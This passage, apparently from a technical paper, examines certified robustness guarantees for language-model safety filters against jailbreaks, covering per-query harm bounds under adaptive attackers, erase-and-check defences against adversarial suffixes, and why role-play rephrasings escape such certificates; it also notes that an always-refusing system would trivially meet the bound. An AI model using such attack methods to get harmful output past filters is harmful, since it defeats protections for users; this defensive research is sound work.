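For at least a fraction $1-\beta$ of requests, each query then has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of producing a harmful output, whatever permitted change the attacker makes. This probability has to apply to the system as deployed, with its actual number of noisy copies and the text that the user receives. If the bound holds for each query regardless of the earlier ones, the chance that any of $N$ tries succeeds is at most $N\varepsilon$, even if the attacker learns from each failure. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the chance over 1,000 tries is at most 0.1%.

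If people or a judge decide what belongs to $F$, the certificate needs an upper limit on the share of harmful answers they miss, measured on answers to attacked prompts. It also needs to state the share of harmless questions that the same system answers, because a program that always refuses would satisfy the formula.

Erase-and-check with a fixed refusal text comes closest to this form. With a deterministic filter and suffixes of up to $d$ tokens, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and $\beta$ is the share of plain requests that the filter misses. To cover role-plays as well, $B(P)$ would have to contain every prompt that makes the same harmful request in other words. Proving that a model refuses everything in that set would first require a definition of the set, which neither a number of edits nor a distance between embeddings provides.
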